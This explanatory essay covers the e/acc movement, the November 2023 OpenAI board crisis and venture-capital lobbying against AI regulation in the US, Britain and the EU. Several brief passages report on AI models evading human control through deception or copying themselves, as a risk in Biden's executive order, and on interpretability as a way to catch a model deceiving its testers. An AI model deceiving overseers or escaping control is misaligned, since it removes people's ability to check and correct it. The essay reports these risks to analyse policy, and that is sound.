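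Organisms that copy themselves use up more energy, so the two founders treat evolution as a case of the same process. They treat intelligence the same way, because a clever animal finds resources faster. They extend the idea to companies and states, which they describe as "meta-organisms" that are made of many people and compete for resources. Markets move resources towards those that use them well, so the founders call capitalism intelligent.

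Verdon and bayeslord begin their policy argument with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links the speed at which a population's average fitness rises to how much its members vary in fitness. They infer that a civilisation should permit as many different experiments as it can, and argue that regulators reduce that variety and rely on models too simple for a chaotic economy. They conclude that people should help the process along, and that restraint is dangerous because a static society eventually loses to one that adapts.

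The physics supports much less than this. The founders cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem," a name that runs separate results together. The exponential comes from a theorem by Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(process) / P(reverse) = e^S

Here S is the entropy that the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If S is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, which helps explain why a broken egg does not mend itself. The theorem does not rank a future with more industry above one with less. England's work does compare outcomes, but the calculation depends on both how easily the system can reach each one and how much heat is released along the way.

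Fisher's theorem has a different limit, because fitness means success in leaving offspring. A population of viruses can improve by this measure just as a population of inventors can. Variety helps only if the rest survive when one fails. Suppose a hundred companies each try a different way of building AI. If a bad method ruins only the company that chose it, the other ninety-nine can learn from the failure. If one of the methods would kill everyone, allowing all hundred guarantees the disaster. The founders' case for experiment therefore assumes, like Andreessen's case for trial and error, that people will be able to correct the worst mistakes.

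### From what physics favours to what people should do

Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen, and concluding what people ought to do requires a further premise. A reader made this point in a comment under the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that it is the "will of the universe" that she die and return her nitrogen to the soil, and describes the chemistry in detail. The chemistry is correct, but it doesn't justify refusing treatment.

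Some followers answered this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because people will lose. If that is true, nobody needs a movement to speed AI up, and the people who want to slow it down can do no harm. But if people can slow AI down, physics does not determine the pace, and the founders have to show that faster is better.

Verdon made a better argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said that a larger civilisation could support many more people, and that the living have a responsibility to those future people to build it. This supplies the missing moral premise and makes most of the thermodynamics unnecessary. It also comes close to the view of many effective altruists that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions.

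However, the same premise makes extinction the worst possible outcome, since it would prevent all those future lives. If humanity could last a billion years, a ten-year delay to AI would lose ten of them, but if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save ten million years on average. Verdon could reply that slowing down does not reduce the danger, or that it leads to decline. He told Fridman that the options were "to grow or die." But the six-month pause that campaigners had asked for falls far short of the "static equilibrium" that the *Notes* attack.

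### What the founders wrote about human extinction

Critics often describe e/acc as content to let humanity die out, which many followers call a smear. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* never mention human extinction or propose harming anyone, but they declare that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." They describe Verdon as a post-humanist who thinks intelligence must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. They add that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared their successors. Many of those species no longer exist, so the comparison treats being replaced as a kind of success.

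The founders also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" machines, which would be intelligent but feel nothing, because they believe conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage. They give no evidence for this. If they are wrong, the process they want to speed up could fill the world with machines that experience nothing, which would be a disaster by their own standards.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defended Verdon by saying that he did not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a reason not to want such a world, but it doesn't make one less likely. More usefully, the commenter also pointed to a disagreement over whether markets alone keep AI aligned with people.

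In the interview, Verdon was more reassuring about people. He expected humans to survive, although the principles he had published did not require it. He thought the most likely future was one in which humans enhance themselves with AI and live alongside machines that are not modelled on biology, though he allowed that "we may dilute ourselves." The host, Lex Fridman, raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the statement on extinction, that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. Verdon replied that people run the systems that are useful to them, much as they bred wolves into dogs. Verdon's reply holds while people choose the systems, but usefulness to humans would count for much less if companies run by AI began to buy most of their services from one another.

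### Liability, auditors and p(doom)

According to The New Atlantis, Verdon and bayeslord repeatedly said that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called "reliability engineering." They objected to fear as the main guide to policy. Verdon told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected that customers would then avoid unreliable products, and that independent auditors would appear because buyers would want proof. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had just proposed that governments fix a share of research budgets for safety, which Verdon thought unnecessary.

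Liability is a reasonable remedy when an AI system gives bad tax advice, but a much weaker one for catastrophes, because a company can pay no more than it owns. A firm worth $1 billion would lose the same amount whether its product did $2 billion or $2 trillion of damage, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue.

Fridman also asked Verdon for his p(doom). Verdon declined to give one, arguing that the future is too chaotic to calculate and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening outcomes. Moments later he called the concentration of AI in the hands of a few companies and governments one of the biggest existential risks, and said it had a "much higher likelihood" than a takeover from science fiction. That comparison is also an estimate, so if chaos rules out forecasting a machine takeover, it also rules out the comparison and his claim that the future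 will be "better and grander statistically."

He also said that he asks people who fear doom to set out each step that leads to it and give each one a probability. The request is fair, but the answers may not support his view. If there are five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of doom is about 3%, which is low but still alarming when the outcome is human extinction.

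### How the label reached investors

*Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* records a conversation on 3 March 2023 in which Andreessen, whose username is pmarca, joined the two founders. It took place nineteen days before the date on the pause letter and three months before Andreessen's first essay. He was therefore talking to committed opponents of AI safety before that spring's campaigns, which suggests that the campaigns did more to prompt him to publish than to change his mind.

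The New Atlantis reports that e/acc caught the attention of people including Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator; Chris Prucha, a co-founder of Notion; Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of the software company Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, an investor in science companies. Some of the people it names put "e/acc" in their online names. Notion's founders had differing views, since Simon Last had signed the statement on extinction.

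People could add "e/acc" to their usernames without accepting its theory of entropy, and investors seem to have taken up the movement's mood more than its physics. The investor Joe Lonsdale interviewed Verdon for a podcast, and his introduction presents e/acc as a cultural answer to "degrowth and doomer movements" and says it could bring about a renaissance in the West. On a Twitter Space in March 2023, the musician Grimes warned the founders that their tone was frightening people and encouraging campaigners to press for regulation.

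Asparouhova links the decision of people who did not work on AI to join e/acc to pride in the technology industry. The public admired technology companies until the mid-2010s, she argues, but after the 2016 US election many people blamed them for harming democracy, and engineers began to feel ashamed of their work. Some tried to repair the damage, some turned to the political right, and others took up causes such as cheaper housing or faster science. Venture funding then fell sharply from its 2022 peak. When AI revived the industry's spirits, some industry leaders signed letters warning about AI, which baffled the e/acc founders. Verdon said he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes."

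This account fits the movement's members better than a theory about thermodynamics does, and it explains why a founder with no AI product would care. But it is an essayist's interpretation, based on podcasts and tweets rather than a survey. It also doesn't explain the timing, because the backlash was about five years old when Verdon sent the first tweet. AI regulation became a realistic possibility only in 2023, the same year prominent investors took up the label.

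The size of the movement is unknown because it had no membership list. The closest measure is the follower count of its main account. Verdon said that he had just passed 50,000 followers when reporters approached him at the end of 2023, and Studio Dirt reported 67,100 shortly after Forbes revealed his name. Both figures are poor measures of how many people agreed with him, since followers included critics, journalists and people who liked the jokes.

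### The man behind Beff Jezos

Publicity after Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI in November 2023 made e/acc known well beyond Twitter. In December, Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos (Fortune, 2023). Forbes journalists had compared recordings of his scientific talks with his voice on Twitter Spaces. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that they had also gone through company filings and a private Facebook account and had contacted his investors, who then warned him.

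Verdon thought this was wrong. He argued that an anonymous account lets readers judge ideas without regard to the writer's job or status, and that executives at AI companies now knew who he was and where to apply pressure. The argument is persuasive for the physics in the *Notes*, which is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but less so for his views on regulation, because he also had a company to protect.

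Verdon had left Google's parent company, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on graphics chips. His startup, Extropic, designs computing hardware for generative AI that uses the random motion of matter rather than suppressing it. He wrote the manifesto at around the time he founded the company, and both draw on much of the same physics. Extropic would gain from fast growth in AI and lose from rules that restricted computing power. His warning that a few suppliers, such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, control AI hardware is reasonable, but it also helps him promote Extropic's hardware. None of this shows that Verdon was insincere, but readers in 2022 could not take it into account.

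### Buterin's defensive version

On 27 November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism*. He shared much of the e/acc outlook. He thought delay was very harmful, and complained that American drug regulators had been too slow to approve Covid tests and vaccines. But he also took seriously the argument that a superintelligent AI might seek power and kill everyone.

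Buterin proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves and being more careful with those that help attackers. For example, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would make both natural and engineered pandemics less deadly, and better computer security reduces the need to hunt down every hacker. He argued that markets do not automatically favour such technologies. The ozone layer began to recover because governments signed an agreement, and solar power became cheap after decades of deliberate support.

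Buterin challenged Verdon's reliance on competition between many AI developers to prevent any of them from gaining too much power. He had tried to maintain a similar balance at Ethereum, where one program, Prysm, once ran on more than 70% of the network. Its share fell below 45% only after people worked to reduce it. He feared that the leader in superintelligent AI could improve itself and pull too far ahead for anyone to restore the balance.

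Buterin was equally wary of handing the technology to one trusted body. In nine small Twitter polls, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly by any company, government or international organisation. The polls reached people who follow Buterin and similar accounts, so they do not measure public opinion, but they are evidence against the assumption that people who distrust regulators must want faster development.

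Buterin recognised that defence has limits. Some technologies help both attackers and defenders, and air filters would not stop a superintelligence. His long-term hope was that people would merge with AI, first through devices that connect brains to computers and perhaps eventually by copying minds into machines. He wanted open-source developers to lead this work rather than venture capital funds. The idea of merging with AI resembles Verdon's hope that humans will enhance themselves, and it has the same weakness, because AI may advance much faster than brain implants.

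Buterin called d/acc "a subspecies of e/acc" that was more selective, and also presented it as a new name for an idea that effective altruists already held. He thanked both Jaan Tallinn and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, for comments on a draft of his essay. Unlike calls for a pause, the essay proposed work that founders could do. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, interviewed Buterin and advertised a programme for people who wanted to start defensive companies. The programme offered twelve weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000.

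### The Leahy debate and the charge of kinship

In February 2024, Verdon spent about three hours debating a more hostile critic, Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) summarises the dispute as one about market forces and regulation, with Leahy arguing for rules and Verdon warning about centralised control.

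The debate began with whether governments should ban any technology at all, then turned to leaded petrol. This example is awkward for anyone who trusts markets to reject harmful products, because drivers bought leaded petrol for decades while it damaged children's brains, and governments had to phase it out. The two also discussed a method for triggering "false vacuum collapse," a hypothetical event that would destroy everything in its path. Anyone who would ban that method accepts that some experiments are too dangerous to leave to the market, and must then decide whether advanced AI is one of them. They spent about ten minutes on the step from "is" to "ought" and only about five on the part listed as being about AI itself.

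Other critics thought e/acc and effective altruism were closely related. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* said that on a five-foot map of ideologies, the two would be about an inch apart, with researchers on present harms some three feet away. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, by Molly White, described both as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. A columnist at the cryptocurrency publication Unchained called them branches of one Silicon Valley ideology and said both lead to authoritarianism, but thought Buterin's position was more nuanced.

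Effective accelerationism and effective altruism resemble each other in how they discuss the far future. Both expect AI to transform the world, and both value the enormous number of minds that might exist later, as Verdon's appeal to future people shows. But they disagree about whether to slow down frontier AI, which was the question before legislators. The comparison also fits only part of effective altruism, which has put a great deal of money into work such as preventing malaria. Mother Jones quotes Verdon as calling charity "a waste" compared with investing in startups, and objects that societies could reduce child deaths and homelessness with tools they already have.

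## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 and how investors read it

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he had the job back by the following Wednesday. The directors said Altman had not been candid with them. Many investors and founders instead blamed effective altruism, treating a dispute about trust between a board and its chief executive as one about fear of AI.

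### Five days in November

According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit because they did not want a single for-profit company to control a superintelligence. OpenAI later created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it. The directors' duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

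By November the board had only six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. According to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, the three outsiders sided with Sutskever, which gave them a majority. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did.

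Brockman resigned the same day. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI lab to run. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept his seat on a new board with the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat.

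### What the investors stood to lose

*OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) named Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz among the firms with money at risk. Most of them had bought shares from existing holders that April, in a $300 million tender offer that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Thrive was about to lead another tender offer at an $86 billion valuation. If the terms were comparable, the $300 million stake would have been worth about $890 million on paper.

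The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price. Microsoft's job offer made matters worse for the venture firms. If Altman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, the other investors would own part of a company with few employees left. Some firms considered suing the directors, but Mathews found it unclear what they would allege. The April deal had given the firms a share of profits but no control.

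Vinod Khosla hedged, posting that his firm wanted Altman back "but will back him in whatever he does next," as Axios reported. A venture investor who believes in a founder can follow him to a new company but may lose the stake in the old one.

The investors had no votes, so they could not reverse the decision themselves. The staff's threat to quit was more powerful, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made it credible. The directors could still choose who ran OpenAI, but that meant little if almost nobody stayed. The staff also had money at stake, because the planned sale would have let them turn shares into cash. An anonymous source told The Free Press that almost all the employees who threatened to quit had an "e/acc mindset." The letter is poor evidence for that, since an employee who feared AI catastrophe could have signed it to protect their savings or because the directors had explained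 so little.

The share sale resumed after Altman returned. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. In February 2024, Gulf News carried a Bloomberg report that the delayed sale was going ahead at an $86 billion valuation and that OpenAI had discussed raising new money at a valuation above $100 billion.

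### How effective altruism got the blame

Khosla criticized the board in an opinion piece for The Information, published before Altman's return. Its subheading referred to "misplaced concern about existential risk." He described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor. He mocked Toner's job title without naming her, and wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He argued that the best companies follow their founders, and that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones."

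That last claim is true of a venture portfolio, but not of a company whose mistakes could kill people who never invested in it. OpenAI's founders had created the board with that kind of company in mind. Khosla's conclusion therefore depends on his view that the danger is imaginary, which he repeated that December.

Other critics' objections did not depend on any view of AI risk. Daniel Loeb, a hedge fund manager whose firm held Microsoft shares, complained of "stunningly poor governance." Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, told Fortune (2023) that the board was too small and needed more legal, cybersecurity and governance experience. Worrying about AI also did not mean siding with the board. Eric Schmidt, who considered AI an existential risk, praised Altman as a hero after the dismissal.

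The effective altruism story had some basis. Toner and McCauley had links to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, an executive at the effective altruist foundation Open Philanthropy, had once sat on the board, and the foundation had given OpenAI at least $30 million, according to Understanding AI. Karnofsky was also married to a founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The movement's reputation had already suffered because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier.

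The employees' letter also alleged that the directors had suggested that destroying the company would be "consistent with its mission," as The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* recounted. This must have alarmed any investor. The statement was defensible under OpenAI's structure, since a nonprofit created to benefit humanity might in some circumstances do so by closing its own business. But closing OpenAI that week would probably have moved its researchers to Microsoft, where the nonprofit's board would have had no say over them.

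On 22 November Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve grade-school maths problems. The report strengthened the impression that a frightening breakthrough lay behind the dismissal. But an OpenAI executive had already told staff in a memo that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not the company's safety practices, and Shear said publicly that week that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

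By December, The Free Press was presenting the crisis as a contest between effective altruists and accelerationists, with the accelerationists now "in control." Altman was an odd champion for them, since he had signed the statement on extinction and asked the Senate to license AI developers. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, and he had signed the same statement. Opponents of the investors told the story in much the same way. Scientific American's opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* complained that rich men had defanged a nonprofit and called the result a "resounding victory for 'effective accelerationists.'"

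Founders were divided. Chris Prucha of Notion told The Free Press that e/acc was fighting a "two-front war" against AI doomers and for a better-run San Francisco. Antonio García Martínez, a founder and author, said that the largest technology firms used AI safety to keep startups from competing. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who gives thousands of dollars a year to AI safety, said that AI "is going to kill us." Founders who relied on OpenAI's models had a more immediate problem, and more than 100 OpenAI customers reportedly contacted Anthropic during the crisis, although Anthropic was the lab with the closest ties to the effective altruists whom many blamed for the panic.

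### The reasons the directors gave later

Toner gave her fullest explanation in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had reported "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots as evidence of lying and manipulation.

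Only one of these complaints is about safety, and it concerns what Altman told the directors, not how dangerous any model was. A board that is supposed to stop unsafe work depends on the chief executive to tell it what the company is doing, so a director who worried about catastrophe had an extra reason to object to being misled. But a director without that worry could have voted to dismiss Altman on the same evidence.

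Toner was defending her own decision, and OpenAI's new board reached a different conclusion. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal, found in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published no full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board. In it, they accused Altman of a pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

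These accounts disagree about whether Altman deserved to lose his job, but they agree that trust was the main issue. None of them supports the idea that the directors acted because they thought a model was about to cause a disaster. The directors share the blame for the confusion, because if they had published Toner's examples on 17 November, Altman's defenders would have had to answer them, and it would have been harder to attribute the whole affair to a belief about the end of the world.

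### Voluntary commitments and "Absolutely not"

Venture firms were already arguing over AI safety three days before the dismissal. On 14 November the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments for startups and the firms that fund them. General Catalyst chief executive Hemant Taneja founded the group with two former Stripe executives, according to Fortune (2023). The Commerce Department commented on the text, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, appeared at the launch in San Francisco.

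According to Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, the group's working members included people from Anthropic, Meta, Salesforce and several startups, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the project. Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI* describes what the five commitments might involve in practice.

| Commitment | What a startup might do |
|---|---|
| Internal governance | Hold regular meetings where staff from across the company discuss its use of AI |
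| Transparency | Publish its aims and the known risks, with a "model card" on the uses and safety tests of each version |
| Forecasting risks and benefits | Assess reliability, security, bias and the data behind the model |
| Auditing and testing | Monitor errors, involve people in decisions and limit unintended uses |
| Ongoing improvement | Repeat the tests and forecasts as the product changes |

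None of the five guidelines is specifically about catastrophe, and most would be familiar to any careful software company. The first 35 investors to sign included General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Felicis, Insight Partners, IVP, Mayfield and Bain Capital. They agreed to encourage their companies to follow the guidelines and to consider them when choosing investments. Nobody would enforce the agreement. The group's director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped founders and investors would hold one another to it, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023).

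The signatories' reasons were largely commercial. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital told Axios (2023) that his firm wanted people to adopt its companies' products widely, which required "a sense of comfort." Taneja presented the commitments as a way to avoid rules that would slow innovation, and urged Silicon Valley not to be antagonistic towards Washington.

Marc Andreessen reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not." Some founders cancelled meetings with the firms that had signed, and the chief executive of a cryptocurrency startup thanked the group for a "very helpful list to not accept money from," as PYMNTS reported. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group Fast.ai, raised the more substantial objection that it was impossible to ensure the safety of a general-purpose model, and that trying to do so would probably make things less safe. Howard was right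 that safety can't be ensured for such a model, as the *All-In* debate about testing general models had already suggested. But most startups sell a product with a particular job, and they can test whether it does that job safely.

The investor Balaji Srinivasan called the commitments a "philosophy of capitulation." In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*, Erik Torenberg, a podcast host and investor, feared they might be a "Trojan horse" for a body with the legal power to decide who could innovate. He argued that social media companies had been apologetic and reasonable, and that their critics had used this against them.

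His co-host, Nathan Labenz, had not signed but considered the commitments common sense. Labenz's company, Waymark, uses AI to write video scripts. He thought it needed far less testing than a frontier lab because the worst outcome he could imagine was an offensive script. He argued that attacking even voluntary standards was the surest way to bring on heavy regulation, because polls showed that the public wanted the government to act. He also suggested that product liability law, which requires manufacturers to take the care that experts in their field would take, could address many of the harms. This lends some support to Torenberg's worry, since a court might treat a published industry standard as evidence of what reasonable care means, even for companies that never signed it.

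Taneja answered his critics the next day. According to PYMNTS, he stressed the importance of open source, acknowledged fears of regulatory capture and promised to help founders of small companies reach the government. General Catalyst had $25 billion in assets and could risk annoying its peers. By February 2024, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counted more than 100 signatories, including venture funds and other technology businesses.

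## Venture capital lobbying in Washington, London and Brussels

Two weeks before investors quarrelled over the voluntary commitments, President Biden signed an executive order that required some AI developers to report to the government. Until then, venture firms had argued about AI risk mostly in essays and podcasts. The order and similar plans in Europe gave them something specific to oppose. In *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), a16z partners Casado, Midha and Torenberg discussed how the change in policy had surprised technologists.

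### Biden's reporting rule

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It covered subjects from privacy to federal hiring, but investors objected mainly to its section on "dual-use foundation models." The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines these as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such threats brought both misuse and loss of control into federal policy: helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

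Companies building such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the models' parameters, and their safety test results. The tests included whether a model could copy itself, as Altman had proposed to the Senate in May. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take about twelve days to reach 10^26.

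The order did not require developers to get a licence or approval before releasing a model. Firstpost's *Red Tape Wishlist* pointed out that the main threshold was above existing models such as GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

### The letter defending open models

Investors had already defended open-weight models in July 2023, when Ben Horowitz, Paul Graham of Y Combinator, Reid Hoffman of Greylock and Peter Hebert of Lux Capital signed a statement published by Meta supporting its decision to release them (Meta, 2023). Four months later, Lux signed the voluntary commitments that Andreessen rejected, so an investor could support open models and still want safety standards.

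Within days of the order, a16z sent Biden an open letter. The signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI lab Mistral, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the programmer John Carmack. McNamara (2023), an engineer who signed, writes in the summary *Open Source AI* that the signatories objected to the order's "broad definitions," argued that open code is safer because outsiders can find its flaws, and asked the administration to keep talking to them.

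Martin Casado, an a16z partner, told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Garry Tan of Y Combinator warned against rules that "only the largest firms can satisfy." This was a weak objection to the reporting threshold as written. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so a company using five times as much computation could afford to write a report. Mistral's only public model at the time had about seven billion parameters and fell outside the definition.

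The signatories had a stronger case about future regulation. The Commerce Department could change the technical conditions whenever it chose. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous, even if the developer had added safeguards. A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot watch for such changes, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. Asking it how it protects the parameters from theft also makes little sense.

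In February 2024, Horowitz told Axios that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture," including its approach to open-source software. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) also reported that startup representatives had been meeting lawmakers and White House officials, and that the AI company Cohere had hired its first head of government relations. But the order's main instruction on open-weight models was to consult the public. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, set out arguments on both sides in its consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In July 2024 it recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being. The letter's signatories had got most of what they wanted on that point before Donald Trump returned to office and rescinded the order on 20 January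 2025.

### The claim that the black box was open

Safety advocates often call AI models black boxes because nobody can fully explain how they reach their answers. In the letter, a16z wrongly claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and so were "ensuring the integrity of open-source code models," but it didn't name any of these advancements. It used the same wording in its evidence to the British House of Lords, and Casado repeated the claim at a US Senate forum on AI.

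Anyone who has a model's file can see all its parameters, but the numbers are unlabelled. A single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot simply read off what each one does. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent and how they produce its answers. In October 2023, weeks before the letter, Anthropic researchers reported real progress, breaking the activity of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 patterns. A person could recognise many of these, such as text in Arabic script or strings of DNA. The model had only one layer, while GPT-3, by then three years old, had 96. The researchers had not fully explained even the small model's behaviour, and nobody could inspect a leading model and certify that it was free of hidden dangers.

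Publishing a model helps researchers by letting them run experiments on its parameters, but it does not reveal what the parameters mean. The second half of a16z's claim is therefore also wrong.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts the reaction. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false." Casado conceded under questioning that it was untrue. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter and called the claim "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue." Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against advanced AI and have a motive to publicise the mistake, but Casado and Carmack themselves admitted it. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that, as far as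 they know, neither the firm nor any signatory told either government of the error.

Carmack's indifference may help explain how the error survived. He and others signed to defend open software, and few of them seem to have examined the supporting claim about interpretability. That claim mattered more to legislators, because if officials could look inside a model and see whether it was deceiving its testers, they would have much less need for the order's other rules.

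The same supplement describes what researchers could do by the end of 2024. Models of the time often answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. A team at the research lab Transluce examined which parts of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, became active on that question, and found some that usually responded to dates, the 11 September attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer.

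Researchers still cannot fully explain how AI models work. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has written that this opacity keeps AI out of some safety-critical work, and that the law blocks its use in mortgage assessments because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, recommends interpretability research as one safeguard among several. The venture firm SignalFire took a very different view from a16z's. Its *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* cites a *New York Times* report that researchers at several labs still struggle to map even small parts of their models.

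By December 2024, Casado was asking the other side for stronger proof. His *Fortune* commentary, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (Casado, 2024), urged governments to base AI policy on evidence, "not existential angst." That is a reasonable standard, but the black-box claim had not met it.

### The House of Lords inquiry

In Britain, where no draft law was at issue, the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry in July 2023 into what the government should do about large language models over the next few years. Ian Hogarth, by then running the government's AI taskforce, appeared at the inquiry's first public hearing alongside a policy executive from Stability AI.

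a16z asked the committee to protect open models and avoid heavy regulation. a16z's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* argued that academics cannot afford to train large models and so need free ones to study, which is a strong point. It also warned that "overbearing regulations" would hand leadership to China. In a passage meant to persuade British peers, the firm wrote that "America's AI leadership is crucial," so it had probably adapted text written for Washington.

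The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report on large language models on 2 February. It thought existential risk almost certain not to materialise within three years, but wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest and most powerful models. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee found the government too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing." Its chair, Tina Stowell, later told the Lords that new laws must not limit open-source development or shut out smaller companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*.

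Much of this matched what a16z had asked for, but the firm was one of many witnesses, and nothing in the record shows that its evidence changed anyone's mind. The investor Nathan Benaich, who had written with Hogarth in 2021 that safety research was lagging, also testified. On Air Street Press, his firm's publication, he summed up the report as a call to reject "the safety panic" and regulatory capture. He may have meant only the government's priorities, but he and Hogarth were now on different sides of a policy argument.

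### Mistral and the EU AI Act

The European Union was much closer to binding rules. Its AI Act began in 2021 as a proposal to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. In June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that build foundation models, general models that others use to build products. By autumn, negotiators were discussing stricter duties for the most powerful models.

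Mistral, which Mensch had co-founded in Paris that spring, wanted the Act to regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. In November France and Germany, soon joined by Italy, opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Germany also had an AI startup to protect, Aleph Alpha. Andrew Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free* (2023) that the two governments had "derailed" the Act, with good reason. The newsletter *AI #38*, which takes catastrophic risk seriously, described the Act as on the verge of collapse "or worse."

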